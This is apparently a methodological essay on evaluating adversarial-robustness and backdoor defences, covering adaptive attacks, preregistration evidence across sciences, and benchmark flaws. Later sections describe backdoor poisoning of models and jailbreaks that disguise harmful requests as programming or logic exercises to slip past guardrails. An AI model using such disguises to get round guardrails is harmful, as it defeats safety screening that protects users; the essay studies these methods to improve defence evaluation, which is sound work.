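The argument breaks down when a classifier answers at random, because one wrong answer may be bad luck. Suppose the noise defence mislabels a particular altered image 5% of the time. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, an attacker who needs only one mistake has a 64% chance of success after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. Even unaltered images would often count as successful attacks under this rule. Athalye and colleagues also reported results under a much stricter rule, which required the classifier to be wrong ten times out of ten. The choice of rule can change the result completely:

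| Chance of a wrong answer each time | Single answer is wrong | At least one of ten is wrong | All ten are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

None of these rules is right for every purpose. An attacker who can keep resubmitting an image needs the model to make only one mistake, while an attacker with a single attempt cares about the average success rate. The number of attempts is therefore part of the threat model, and the team has to fix it in advance.

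Keeping the strongest attack can also exaggerate its success when the classifier's answers vary randomly. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier half the time. A researcher tests each attack's altered image five times, keeps the one that succeeded more often and reports its success rate from those same five tests. The reported rate will average 62%. The researcher can avoid this exaggeration by testing the chosen image again with new random draws, as the invented team's plan already requires.

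The same formula applies when a fallible evaluator decides whether an attack succeeded. If a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing each failed attempt, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one apparent success 87% of the time. The attack with the highest score may just be the best at fooling the judge, and evaluators can disagree widely, as discussed in an earlier section. Standard image tests largely avoid this problem because each image has a known label and the allowed change is too small to alter what the image shows. In the contest Brown and colleagues proposed, attackers may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, so human judges must agree unanimously on what the picture shows.

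A comparison of two networks can also be wrong even when both measured accuracies are correct upper bounds, because the difference between two upper bounds is not itself a bound. Suppose the defended and undefended networks both have a true robust accuracy of 45%. If the attacks get the undefended network down to 46% but the defended one only to 52%, the defence appears to add 6 points, when the difference comes entirely from unequal attacks.

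### Freezing the limits and leaving the attack free

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Security evaluation therefore also requires a freeze, but of the defence rather than the attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data.

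The team can let attackers adapt to the defence and still fix the attack before the final evaluation. The team first freezes the defence and the attacker's limits. A separate group then develops the strongest attack it can on the pilot images, within those limits. Finally, that group freezes its code and runs it on the evaluation images.

The team would replace the long PGD entry in its preregistration with limits such as these:

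| Limit | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Attackers have the code and weights of both networks; they know how the noise is generated but not which values will be drawn |
| Perturbation budget | No colour value changes by more than 8/255 or leaves the range from 0 to 1 |
| Compute budget | Up to 80,000 gradient calculations per image for each network; three weeks of development, with equal time for each network |
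| Success criterion | The network mislabels the submitted image in one new prediction, by majority vote over 100 new noise draws |
| Stopping rule | Stop when doubling the steps and trying two new kinds of attack lower robust accuracy on the pilot images by less than 0.5 points for each network; if time runs out first, report that the attack was still improving |

The compute budget is the most debatable entry. The team originally planned to attack the defended network with 200 steps, ten restarts and 20 noise draws per step, or 40,000 gradient calculations per image. The undefended network needed only 2,000 because it has no noise to average over. If the team had limited both attacks to 2,000, the defence would have had an advantage just because attacking it takes more computation. Athalye and colleagues object to such limits, arguing that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one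 does not make a defence more robust. The budget should therefore be large enough that it rarely decides the result. A tight limit makes sense only if real attackers face one, for example because a service limits how many images they can submit.

Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps does not make an attack more successful. This is a sensible stopping rule but not a sufficient one, as another of the 13 defences shows. It used a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its inventors' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this while raising the correct class's score just as much, which left the answer unchanged. More steps would not have fixed this. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one wrong class relative to the others, trying each wrong class in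 turn, and robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The invented team's stopping rule therefore requires new kinds of attack as well as more steps. Testing could still end too early if the attackers run out of good ideas.

A separate attack group removes one conflict of interest, since the people who built the defence have little reason to break it. The contest proposed by Brown and colleagues goes furthest in separating the two roles. Defenders would publish their code and trained model, and any qualified team could submit up to ten attacks a day. A single confident mistake on an image that the judges accept would break the defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. The proposal fixes the attackers' access, the success criterion and the stopping rule, but leaves the attack itself completely open.

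Surviving for 90 days means little if few skilled people try to break the classifier, which is one reason to offer attackers prizes too. The contest tests whether a classifier ever makes a confident mistake, so it couldn't show that the noise defence raises robust accuracy by 2 points. To test that claim, attackers need to work on both the defended and undefended networks. If they are paid only for breaking the defended one, they might neglect the other and make the defence look worse than it is.

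If a defence is deterministic, the attackers could even develop their attack on the evaluation images and the upper bound would still be valid. The invented team needs the pilot images because its defence is random and because it is comparing two networks.

### What a free attack costs

Leaving the attack open makes results harder to compare across papers. Croce and Hein tested ME-Net using AutoAttack with averaged gradients, while Tramèr and colleagues used an attack tailored to it, both at ε = 8/255. The version trained on attacked images had 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32% under the tailored attack. The version without such training had 18.2% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15% under the tailored attack. The two groups may have tested different trained networks and scored random answers differently, so these figures don't establish which attack was stronger. They do show that an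 attack made for one defence is not automatically better than a good general one.

The hypothetical team can recover some comparability by reporting two results for each network, one from a version of AutoAttack adapted for random classifiers and one from the tailored attack. If the tailored attack lowers the defended network's score by 12 points and the undefended network's by 1, the standard attack had overstated the defence's benefit by about 11 points. RobustBench's two columns allow a similar check, although they will show the same number for a defence that nobody has tested with another attack.

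The result also depends more on the attackers' skill. Tramèr and colleagues broke the 13 defences with already well-known techniques, so the inventors could have used them too. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying an attack first on defences that are known to be broken, or on models with a deliberate flaw. The team could check its attackers' skill by requiring them to pass such a test before they start. If they can't break a defence that others have already broken, their failure against the new one is weak evidence of robustness.

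Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, but AI agents may change this. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified tasks but only 13% of those using real defence code. A stronger model reached 21% on the real code, and current models would probably do better. A team could freeze the agent's version, instructions and compute budget while still letting it adapt its attack to each defence, so different laboratories could repeat the same adaptive test. Human attackers would still be useful, because defenders could learn what that agent tends to miss.

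The attackers should also log everything they try, including failures and the time spent on each network. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, which teaches readers little about how to find one. In the invented team's comparison, the log would also let readers check whether the attackers made a serious attempt on both networks. The team should date the robust accuracy it reports, since someone may find a stronger attack later. It can add that result beside the preregistered one, but it should put the same new effort into attacking the other network before comparing the two again.

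## Does registering in advance stop selection in practice?

Fixing settings in advance removes selection bias only if researchers write a specific plan before seeing results, follow it and report what happened. Medicine, psychology and economics have more experience with registration than machine learning does, and their results are mixed. None of the studies below randomly assigned researchers to register or not, which would be the clearest test. Most compare different periods, or researchers who chose to register with researchers who didn't, so other differences may explain part of the result.

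### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Every later trial was registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

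Investigators who register have to name their main outcome in advance, so they can't pick the most successful of many measurements afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin found a sign that this mattered, because 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, the share of successes might have stayed close to 57%.

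Nearly half of the later trials received their first funding before 1997, when the US passed the law that created the registry, so their investigators can't have registered them there at the start. They may still have registered them before seeing results.

The later trials also used indirect measures, such as blood pressure or artery width, less often. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used one, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change doesn't explain the fall in positive results, even though indirect measures are usually easier to improve than death rates. Among the remaining trials, which mostly counted events such as deaths and heart attacks, 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with only 1 of 21 later ones.

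Ordinary heart care also improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design can't establish causation. Because all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, no analysis of these 55 trials could separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000.

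### Do researchers follow their plans?

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the outcomes its investigators had specified before the trial began, and found undisclosed discrepancies in 58 papers. The papers reported 76% of the 97 prespecified primary outcomes as primary outcomes, and only 55% of the 818 prespecified secondary outcomes anywhere. They also included 365 new outcomes, about five per trial, without stating that they were new.

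Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Editors at one of the two, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial, so few readers are likely to make it.

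An audit like this doesn't need a comparison group to show that papers depart from their plans. It can't show why they did, or how many conclusions would have been different if they had followed them, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't address either question. They do cite a 2015 review of earlier audits, eight of which looked at the direction of the switches. The switches favoured significant results in half the trials.

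*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined every article that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The researchers could compare the preregistered plan with the published article for 27 studies. Two studies followed the plan throughout, and one disclosed every departure from it. The other 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12).

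Some departures in the sample were trivial. One team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. But a researcher who changes the exclusions or the analysis after seeing the data regains much of the freedom that a plan is meant to remove.

### Do registered studies report fewer positive results?

If registration prevents selection, registered studies should confirm their hypotheses less often. Three comparisons in psychology give different answers.

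Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, studied registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. They took the first hypothesis from each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers.

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left registered reports out. They matched 193 studies with ordinary preregistrations to 193 unregistered studies on similar topics from the same year, and tried to count every hypothesis instead of only the first.

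In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared registered hypotheses in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, with those in unregistered papers from the same journals and years. The registered hypotheses came from a University of Edinburgh registry that reviews every plan for a confirmatory study, usually asks for revisions, and posts the final version publicly. Researchers can't change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

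| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | 16% | 46.6% |

The 52-point gap for registered reports can't be due only to selection within studies, because journals using this format also can't reject a paper for a negative result. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt.

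The second comparison is closer to what most machine-learning teams would do, and it found no difference in the share of positive results. But if that share is 68% for unregistered studies, the 99% interval for preregistered ones runs from about 55% to 79%, so a moderate reduction remains possible. The preregistered studies also had larger samples (a median of 216 participants, compared with 116), which makes real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for sample size didn't reveal a difference. Van den Akker and colleagues warn that researchers who choose to preregister may differ from others in ways that rule out causal claims.

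Parapsychology is a useful test because most scientists doubt that the effects exist, so a positive result there is more likely to be an error. Registration seems to have helped a great deal, but Watt co-founded the registry. Some of the gap is also probably publication bias, because the registered group includes unpublished results posted on the registry, while the unregistered group contains only published papers.

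The 16% success rate is also well above the 5% expected by chance. Only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies on the registry had posted results, but even if the other 15 had tested a similar number of hypotheses each and all of those had failed, about 11% of all hypotheses would have succeeded. Wiseman and Watt mention poor randomisation and sensory leakage, which registration can't fix, as possible reasons for the high rate.

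They think registries work only when someone scrutinises the plans and keeps them public. Pick, Takola and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider review of the literature in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. They find much clearer evidence for registered reports than for ordinary preregistration, and suggest that this may be because researchers don't follow their plans. Both explanations are plausible, but the three comparisons also differ in subject, counting method and choice of control group.

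### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, a registration may contain almost no plan. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information, and about half of the researchers who use it add an analysis plan stating which hypotheses they will test and how.

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this difference to find out which part matters. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 reported preregistered trials, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

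Researchers looked for p-hacking, which means adjusting or selecting analyses to get a significant p-value. One sign of it is an excess of results that only just pass the 5% threshold. Registration alone made no detectable difference, but registered trials with an analysis plan showed fewer signs of p-hacking and publication bias around that threshold.

This supports writing a detailed plan, although 44 articles is a small group and their authors may have been more careful to begin with. Brodeur and colleagues add that the benefit might not last if journals required plans, since researchers could then write them just to satisfy the rule. A robustness study that registers only an intention to test whether noise helps is like the 39 articles without a plan.

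Their own study had a similar weakness. They wrote their plan after collecting the test results but before recording which trials had registrations or plans. Because they can't prove that they did no analysis before writing the plan, they ask readers to treat the study as exploratory.

### Two attempts in machine learning

The preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried something closer to registered reports. Researchers submitted papers without results, and reviewers decided whether to accept them before the experiments took place. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) mention no later workshops and give no figures on whether the accepted proposals produced fewer positive results than ordinary papers. They consider the format harder to run than simple preregistration because someone has to find qualified reviewers for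 every proposal.

Hofman and colleagues propose a lighter procedure with two forms. Researchers complete the first before any training, listing the research question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the training and test data, the performance measure and the competing methods. They then train and tune models as usual. Just before the test, they complete the second form, which records the final model, its seeds and settings, whether anyone has already used the test data, and any changes from the first form.

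The form comes early because researchers can make a problem look easy by redefining it during training, without using the test data. Hofman and colleagues illustrate this with earlier work on predicting how often people would share a social-media post. A model that predicted only whether a post would get at least ten shares was close to 100% accurate, because very few posts do, while a model that predicted the number of shares explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

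The hypothetical noise-defence team could use the same two forms. It would fix ε, the network and the size of the gain it claims in the first form, before the pilot, and σ and the trained networks in the second, after the pilot.

Hofman and colleagues tried the two forms with six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions. Each student built a model that predicted depression in teenagers, filling in the forms along the way. One student wanted to register two versions of the problem without saying which would count. Several had to be reminded to commit to their variables or to a way of filling in missing data. Another student decided during training that a different way of filling in missing data would be better, but kept to the plan. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half of the students described steps that reused the test data.

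The sessions show that the forms expose decisions researchers would otherwise leave open, but they can't show that the forms prevent selection. There was no comparison group, and the organisers released the test data only in the final stage, so the students couldn't have looked at it early even without a form. The reminders also came from the organisers, so a researcher working alone would not get them.

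### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, addresses a weakness of ordinary preregistration for AI, which is that researchers can privately run an existing model before registering. Under the paper's method, they register the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the procedure on the first qualifying model to be released. They can't run that model before registering because its developer hasn't released it yet.

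The test used two tasks with known answers. In the diet task, a language model read two days of food diaries from each of 100 people and decided which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a researcher claiming that people ate less on the second day would be wrong. In the review task, the model labelled each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. People presumably wrote all of them, since public chatbots did not yet exist.

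Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on each model, some with a prompt that leaned towards the false conclusion. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time in the diet task, or labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI in the review task. Successful configurations failed on the next model in 32 of 44 cases (72.7%) in the diet task and 17 of 23 (73.9%) in the review task.

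Thomas and colleagues deliberately set the threshold for the diet task at 53% so that they could detect small shifts, but that is very low for a test with 100 items. The standard error is 5 points, so a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A significant result at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 valid results reached 59%, both from one model that gave many invalid answers.

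We can use their full results to check how much. If manipulation gives a configuration a lasting bias, configurations that reached the threshold on one model should reach it on the next more often than other configurations do.

| Result on one model | Reached the threshold on the next model, diet task | Reached the threshold on the next model, review task |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
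| Below the threshold | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

In the diet task, success on one model barely predicted success on the next. Configurations that had failed on one model failed on the next 76% of the time, compared with 73% for those that had succeeded. Most of the apparent manipulations in this task therefore look like luck. In the review task, success carried over more often than expected by chance, so some configurations probably had a lasting bias, although 23 cases are too few to be sure.

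The new test removed the effect of luck, as intended, so this isn't an argument against the procedure. But the headline percentages depend largely on how often any configuration reaches a lenient threshold, so they don't measure how well registration would stop a determined researcher. A stricter threshold and several thousand items would give a better estimate.

The preregistered part of the study has a stronger design because it tested Grok 4.20, which came out after the registration. Of the seven configurations that had reached the threshold on the model just before it, six failed on Grok 4.20. Even if the seven cases are independent, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%. In the diet task, one of the six configurations that had succeeded before succeeded again, as did two of the five that had not succeeded before.

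Thomas and colleagues also checked that the procedure doesn't hide real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often. The next model then confirmed a detected effect about as often as a repeat test on the same model did. The median wait for the next qualifying release was about ten days.

The procedure suits claims about a general method, such as a defence meant to protect any language model. A team could register the defence and the attacker's limits, then apply both to the next open model. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the earlier success might have been luck or the defence might not suit the new model.

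### How selection survives registration

The simplest way to defeat advance registration is to register after seeing the results. This is difficult to do secretly with a new medical trial, which takes years and involves many people, but a benchmark run may take one person an afternoon on a private machine. Late registration also happens openly. Many of the older heart trials appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov only after publication. Brodeur and colleagues cite a count in which only 1,153 of about 2,165 trials on the economics registry qualified as preregistered.

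If the hypothetical team registers the winner of its 36 configurations and reruns it with the same seeds and images, it will get exactly the same score, including the part due to luck. New seeds would remove only the luck in training, so the choice of images would still favour the winner.

The remedy is to test on something the team could not have seen, such as images collected after the registration or a model released later. An outside organiser can also keep the test images secret, as in the prediction contests that Hofman and colleagues describe, where teams submit answers without seeing the correct ones. For a robustness benchmark, the organiser would need the networks themselves to attack them. The organiser also has to limit submissions, because a team that gets a score for every attempt can select on images it has never seen.

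A team can also file several plans and mention only the one that worked. If it privately registers a separate plan for each of its four noise scales, a useless defence has up to a 19% chance of passing at least one test, assuming independent results. Waiting for a future model doesn't prevent this. On Grok 4.20, three of the 11 configurations reached the threshold in the diet task and two did in the review task, so a researcher with 11 private plans could have reported a false success on either task.

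Thomas and colleagues point out that the registries offer some protection. AsPredicted blocks nearly identical submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a delay. A permanent public list, like the one at Edinburgh, is better because readers can see all the plans at once. Readers may still have to look in more than one place. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, spread over two registries and a protocol.

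Honest researchers can also write vague plans. Claesen and colleagues had to exclude seven of the 38 plans in their sample before comparing plans with papers, because those seven lacked basic detail. Six of them did not include a statistical analysis. Researchers rarely notice such gaps in their own plans because they already know what they mean, so someone else has to read the plan before the results exist. The invented team could ask a colleague to set up the whole evaluation from the written plan alone, and treat every question the colleague asks as a gap to fill before registering.

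Both audits found undisclosed deviations even when the plan was precise and public. Reviewers of a registered report check the finished paper against the plan. For a benchmark, a program can do much of this check by comparing the frozen configuration file with the one that produced the scores. The rest is easier to check if the paper lists each item of the plan beside what the team did, which would spare readers the hours that Goldacre and colleagues spent on each trial.

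Finally, a team may follow its plan and then leave a failed study unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each register a test of a useless defence, and only the five that pass by chance publish their results. Readers will find five properly registered studies that all reach the wrong conclusion. A public registry at least shows that the other 95 plans existed, although readers may not know whether those studies failed or never finished. On the Edinburgh registry, researchers had reported five of the 15 missing studies as discontinued, and eight had not yet returned results.

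Accepting papers before their results are known, as at the NeurIPS workshops, removes most of the reason to hide a failure. An organiser who runs the test can go further by publishing every score, even if the team no longer wants it published. The invented team would hand over its trained networks and its plan, and would learn the result at the same time as everyone else. It would need an organiser able to attack a randomised defence properly, and few teams with a new defence could find one today.

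## What errors does a perfect freeze leave untouched?

Suppose the invented team publishes a precise plan before any run, an outside organiser carries out the evaluation, and every score is made public. Selection then adds nothing to the measured gain, but the gain can still mislead because freezing the settings doesn't ensure that they are correct, complete or representative. An attack too weak to expose a defence, discussed earlier, is one of several errors that can remain.

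### A schedule that never took effect

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. A defence is a method meant to remove the backdoor from the trained model. BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, scores defences partly by how much they lower clean accuracy, measured as the attacked model's clean accuracy before the defence minus its clean accuracy afterwards.

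Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks had a faulty training schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which tends to improve the final accuracy. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the schedule first lowers it after 100 passes through the data, which is when training ends. The original code for these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench shortened the training but kept the old schedule, so the learning rate never falls and the models are under-trained.

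Several defences work by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more, on clean data. This raises the accuracy of an under-trained model, so the defence seems to improve it. To measure what the defences do to a model without a backdoor, Xu and colleagues also ran them on a "twin", trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000, too few to install a backdoor. (BackdoorBench's code does not accept zero.) They called the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the weight of an empty container.

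They then swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets, an attack whose schedule works, and changed nothing else. The table gives averages over 11 seeds, and the last column also averages over three defences.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before the defence | Accuracy lost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as shipped | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet, swapped | Falls gradually | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
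| BadNets, as shipped | Falls gradually | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets, swapped | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

Changing the schedule reversed the sign for both attacks, and the average over the three defences had the expected sign for all 44 twins. Fine-tuning shows why, since it brought the WaNet twin to about 93.5% accuracy from the lower start and 93.7% from the higher one. If a defence always leaves a model near the same accuracy L, the accuracy drop is the starting accuracy minus L, which is negative when the model starts below L.

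One of the researchers read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and found that in two of them, the claim that the defence did not reduce accuracy depended on the under-trained models. One of these defences, CGD, had reportedly improved clean accuracy by 3.4% on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues reran CGD, it also raised the twin's accuracy by 2.43 points under the faulty schedule, but lowered it by 0.41 points under the working one. None of the 48 papers mentioned that the models were under-trained.

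Preregistration would not have prevented this error. The schedule was public and the same for every defence, and BackdoorBench's 2022 paper listed it for two of the three attacks. The error hardly changes the ranking of defences against any one attack, because they all start from the same model. But it does change averages over several attacks, and it affects claims that a defence has no downside.

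Two easy checks would have caught the error: printing the learning rate after every pass, and running each defence on a model with nothing to remove. The invented team needs similar checks. Its plan specifies σ = 0.12 for colour values from 0 to 1, but image software often divides those values by about 0.25 first. If the code adds the noise after that step, the noise scale in the original colour values is 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, half the smallest value the team considered. The team can catch this by subtracting the clean images from the noisy ones and measuring the standard deviation of the difference.

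### How the study's own registrations fared

Xu and colleagues wrote 25 preregistrations and kept them on their own machines, not in an outside registry. They already knew the results for the two shipped schedules when they registered the swap, so only the two swapped rows in the table were real predictions, and both were correct.

Many of their other predictions failed. Their scorecard for the schedule experiments lists about 90 predictions, and roughly two in five failed at least in part. Some failed because a rule set in advance had voided the runs needed to test them. For example, at a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the attacks did not install a backdoor, so the researchers counted all four predictions for that experiment as failures.

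They also learned from other failed predictions. They had predicted that fine-tuning would bring twins with different starting points close together on a second architecture, but the twins stayed 1.72 points apart, so the formula with a fixed L is not general. They had also expected more poisoned data to raise the reported cost of defences. It fell for all eight defences against BadNets, so they registered a prediction that it would fall for two other attacks, but none of the four comparisons showed a fall.

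Another failed prediction concerned ANP, a defence that removes parts of the network. BackdoorBench chooses how much to remove based on attack success on the test set. The researchers tried a rule that doesn't use attack success and predicted that ANP's tare would change by less than a point, but on BadNets it rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. BackdoorBench's rule was fixed in advance and openly described, but it still uses the test data to choose how much to remove every time someone runs it.

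The researchers also list six decisions they made after they had data. For two of these, they wrote the rule before seeing the results it would affect. Of the other four, the most consequential was excluding a run in which a defence had reduced a twin's accuracy to 50.6%. Without that run, the defence's average accuracy loss was 2.41 points, with a 95% interval from 1.50 to 3.33. With it, the average was 10.67 points, with an interval from −12.25 to 33.59. They published both versions. The remaining three decisions concerned the settings for one rerun defence, whether to retrain an unsuitable twin, and how to group attacks in a chart.

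None of the six affects the swap between WaNet and BadNets, and the swap also appeared on CIFAR-100 and on a second architecture. The main finding is therefore well supported, although the researchers were less successful at predicting the size of the effect elsewhere.

### A setting that nobody listed

A plan can also omit a setting because nobody realises it is a setting. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found an example in tests of guardrails, which screen requests before they reach a language model. The attacker disguises a harmful request, for instance as a programming exercise or a problem in formal logic. The evaluation code can then pass the guardrail either the disguised prompt or the original request, which benchmarks also store.

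A guardrail in real use never sees the original request. The choice nevertheless made a large difference for one guardrail tested with two models, two disguises and 100 requests for each combination:

| Text given to the guardrail | Requests blocked out of 100 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | None | 39–60% |
| Disguised prompt | 28–30 | 25–48% |
| Original request | 98 | 1% |

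A plan could name the guardrail, models, attacks, requests and judge without revealing which of the last two rows it would produce.

The effect depended on the defence. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases prompts and compares the answers, did equally well with either text. ECSO checks the model's answer and may write a new one. Its largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to a non-significant 3 points when it received only what an attacker would send. Those two figures come from different days, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons with both texts in one campaign, the gap was still 23 to 49 points.

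The registered prediction was that the original request would help ECSO mainly at the step where it judges whether an answer is harmful. This was wrong. Supplying the request there changed attack success by no more than 4 points, and none of the changes was significant. The benefit came from the later step, where ECSO writes a new answer, and was significant in two of the four combinations. At that step the model was answering the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the test no longer measured the defence against the attack.

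The error came from ECSO's reference implementation, which has a single field for the prompt and uses it at every step. Researchers who copy it faithfully can therefore give the defence the wrong text without deciding to. Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in other evaluation code, but they found no other published score that had been inflated as a result. Freezing the code would have locked in this setting along with the rest and made the wrong result reproducible.

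The invented team could also make the opposite mistake and give its attackers too much information. Its plan calls for new noise draws in the final prediction. If the code resets the random number generator before each prediction, the attack and the final test may use the same noise, which would make the defence look weaker than it is. The team would catch either problem by saving the exact input to every component for a few images and checking whether the component would have that input in real use.

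Researchers often don't report much more obvious settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Of the full texts that dealt with reasoning models, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning mode was on.

### Seeds and training data

Most careful plans list the random seeds, but they can still hold too much else constant. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained models on five tasks while changing one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each source in training. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about the same amount as changing the initial weights.

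They therefore recommend varying as many sources as possible at once. Runs that have something in common, such as the same training images, also have the same luck from it. If each of k results has variance v and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

v · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

and extra runs reduce only the second term.

The invented team trains all five pairs of networks on the same 45,000 images. Suppose that randomness in training gives the measured gain a standard deviation of 2 points, and that half of this variance comes from the choice of training images. Ignoring variation from the choice of test images, the average of five pairs then has a standard error of 1.55 points. The team would estimate only about 0.63 from the spread between its pairs, because they share the same training images and the spread therefore excludes variation from that choice. Without any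 extra training runs, the team could resample the training images for each pair, as Bouthillier and colleagues did. This would bring the real standard error closer to 0.89 and make the estimate from the spread more accurate.

Robustness can vary between seeds much more than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They used a program that tries to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no change within ε alters the network's answer. Across the networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

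Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers on improving certified robustness, whose largest gains ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, reported without confidence intervals. The comparison is probably too harsh, because Le and Cao's networks had only ordinary training, while the 11 papers present methods designed to make robustness provable, whose results may vary much less. The choice of ε also magnifies the spread. The average score fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001, so small differences in the change that networks tolerate can produce very different scores. On a set of Mars photographs, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

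More test images would not have removed the spread in results between seeds on MNIST, because the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other (the correlation was at least 0.966). A seed fixed in advance gives a single fair draw from this distribution, so the remedy is to train with several seeds and report the spread.

### A test set that everyone knows

The hypothetical team disclosed that two of its members already knew the CIFAR-10 test images. But even a newcomer would choose settings from papers that report results on those images. If a noise scale became popular partly because it happened to do well on them by chance, it will keep some of that advantage in a new test on the same images.

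Two large studies suggest that the effect on ordinary accuracy is small. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided each drop into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, from fitting models to the old test images;
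- a distribution gap, from differences between the old and new kinds of image;
- sampling error in the new test set.

The new test sets were large enough to rule out sampling error as the main cause. To separate the other two possible causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the later, higher-scoring models should have gained little on the new ones. The most likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder.

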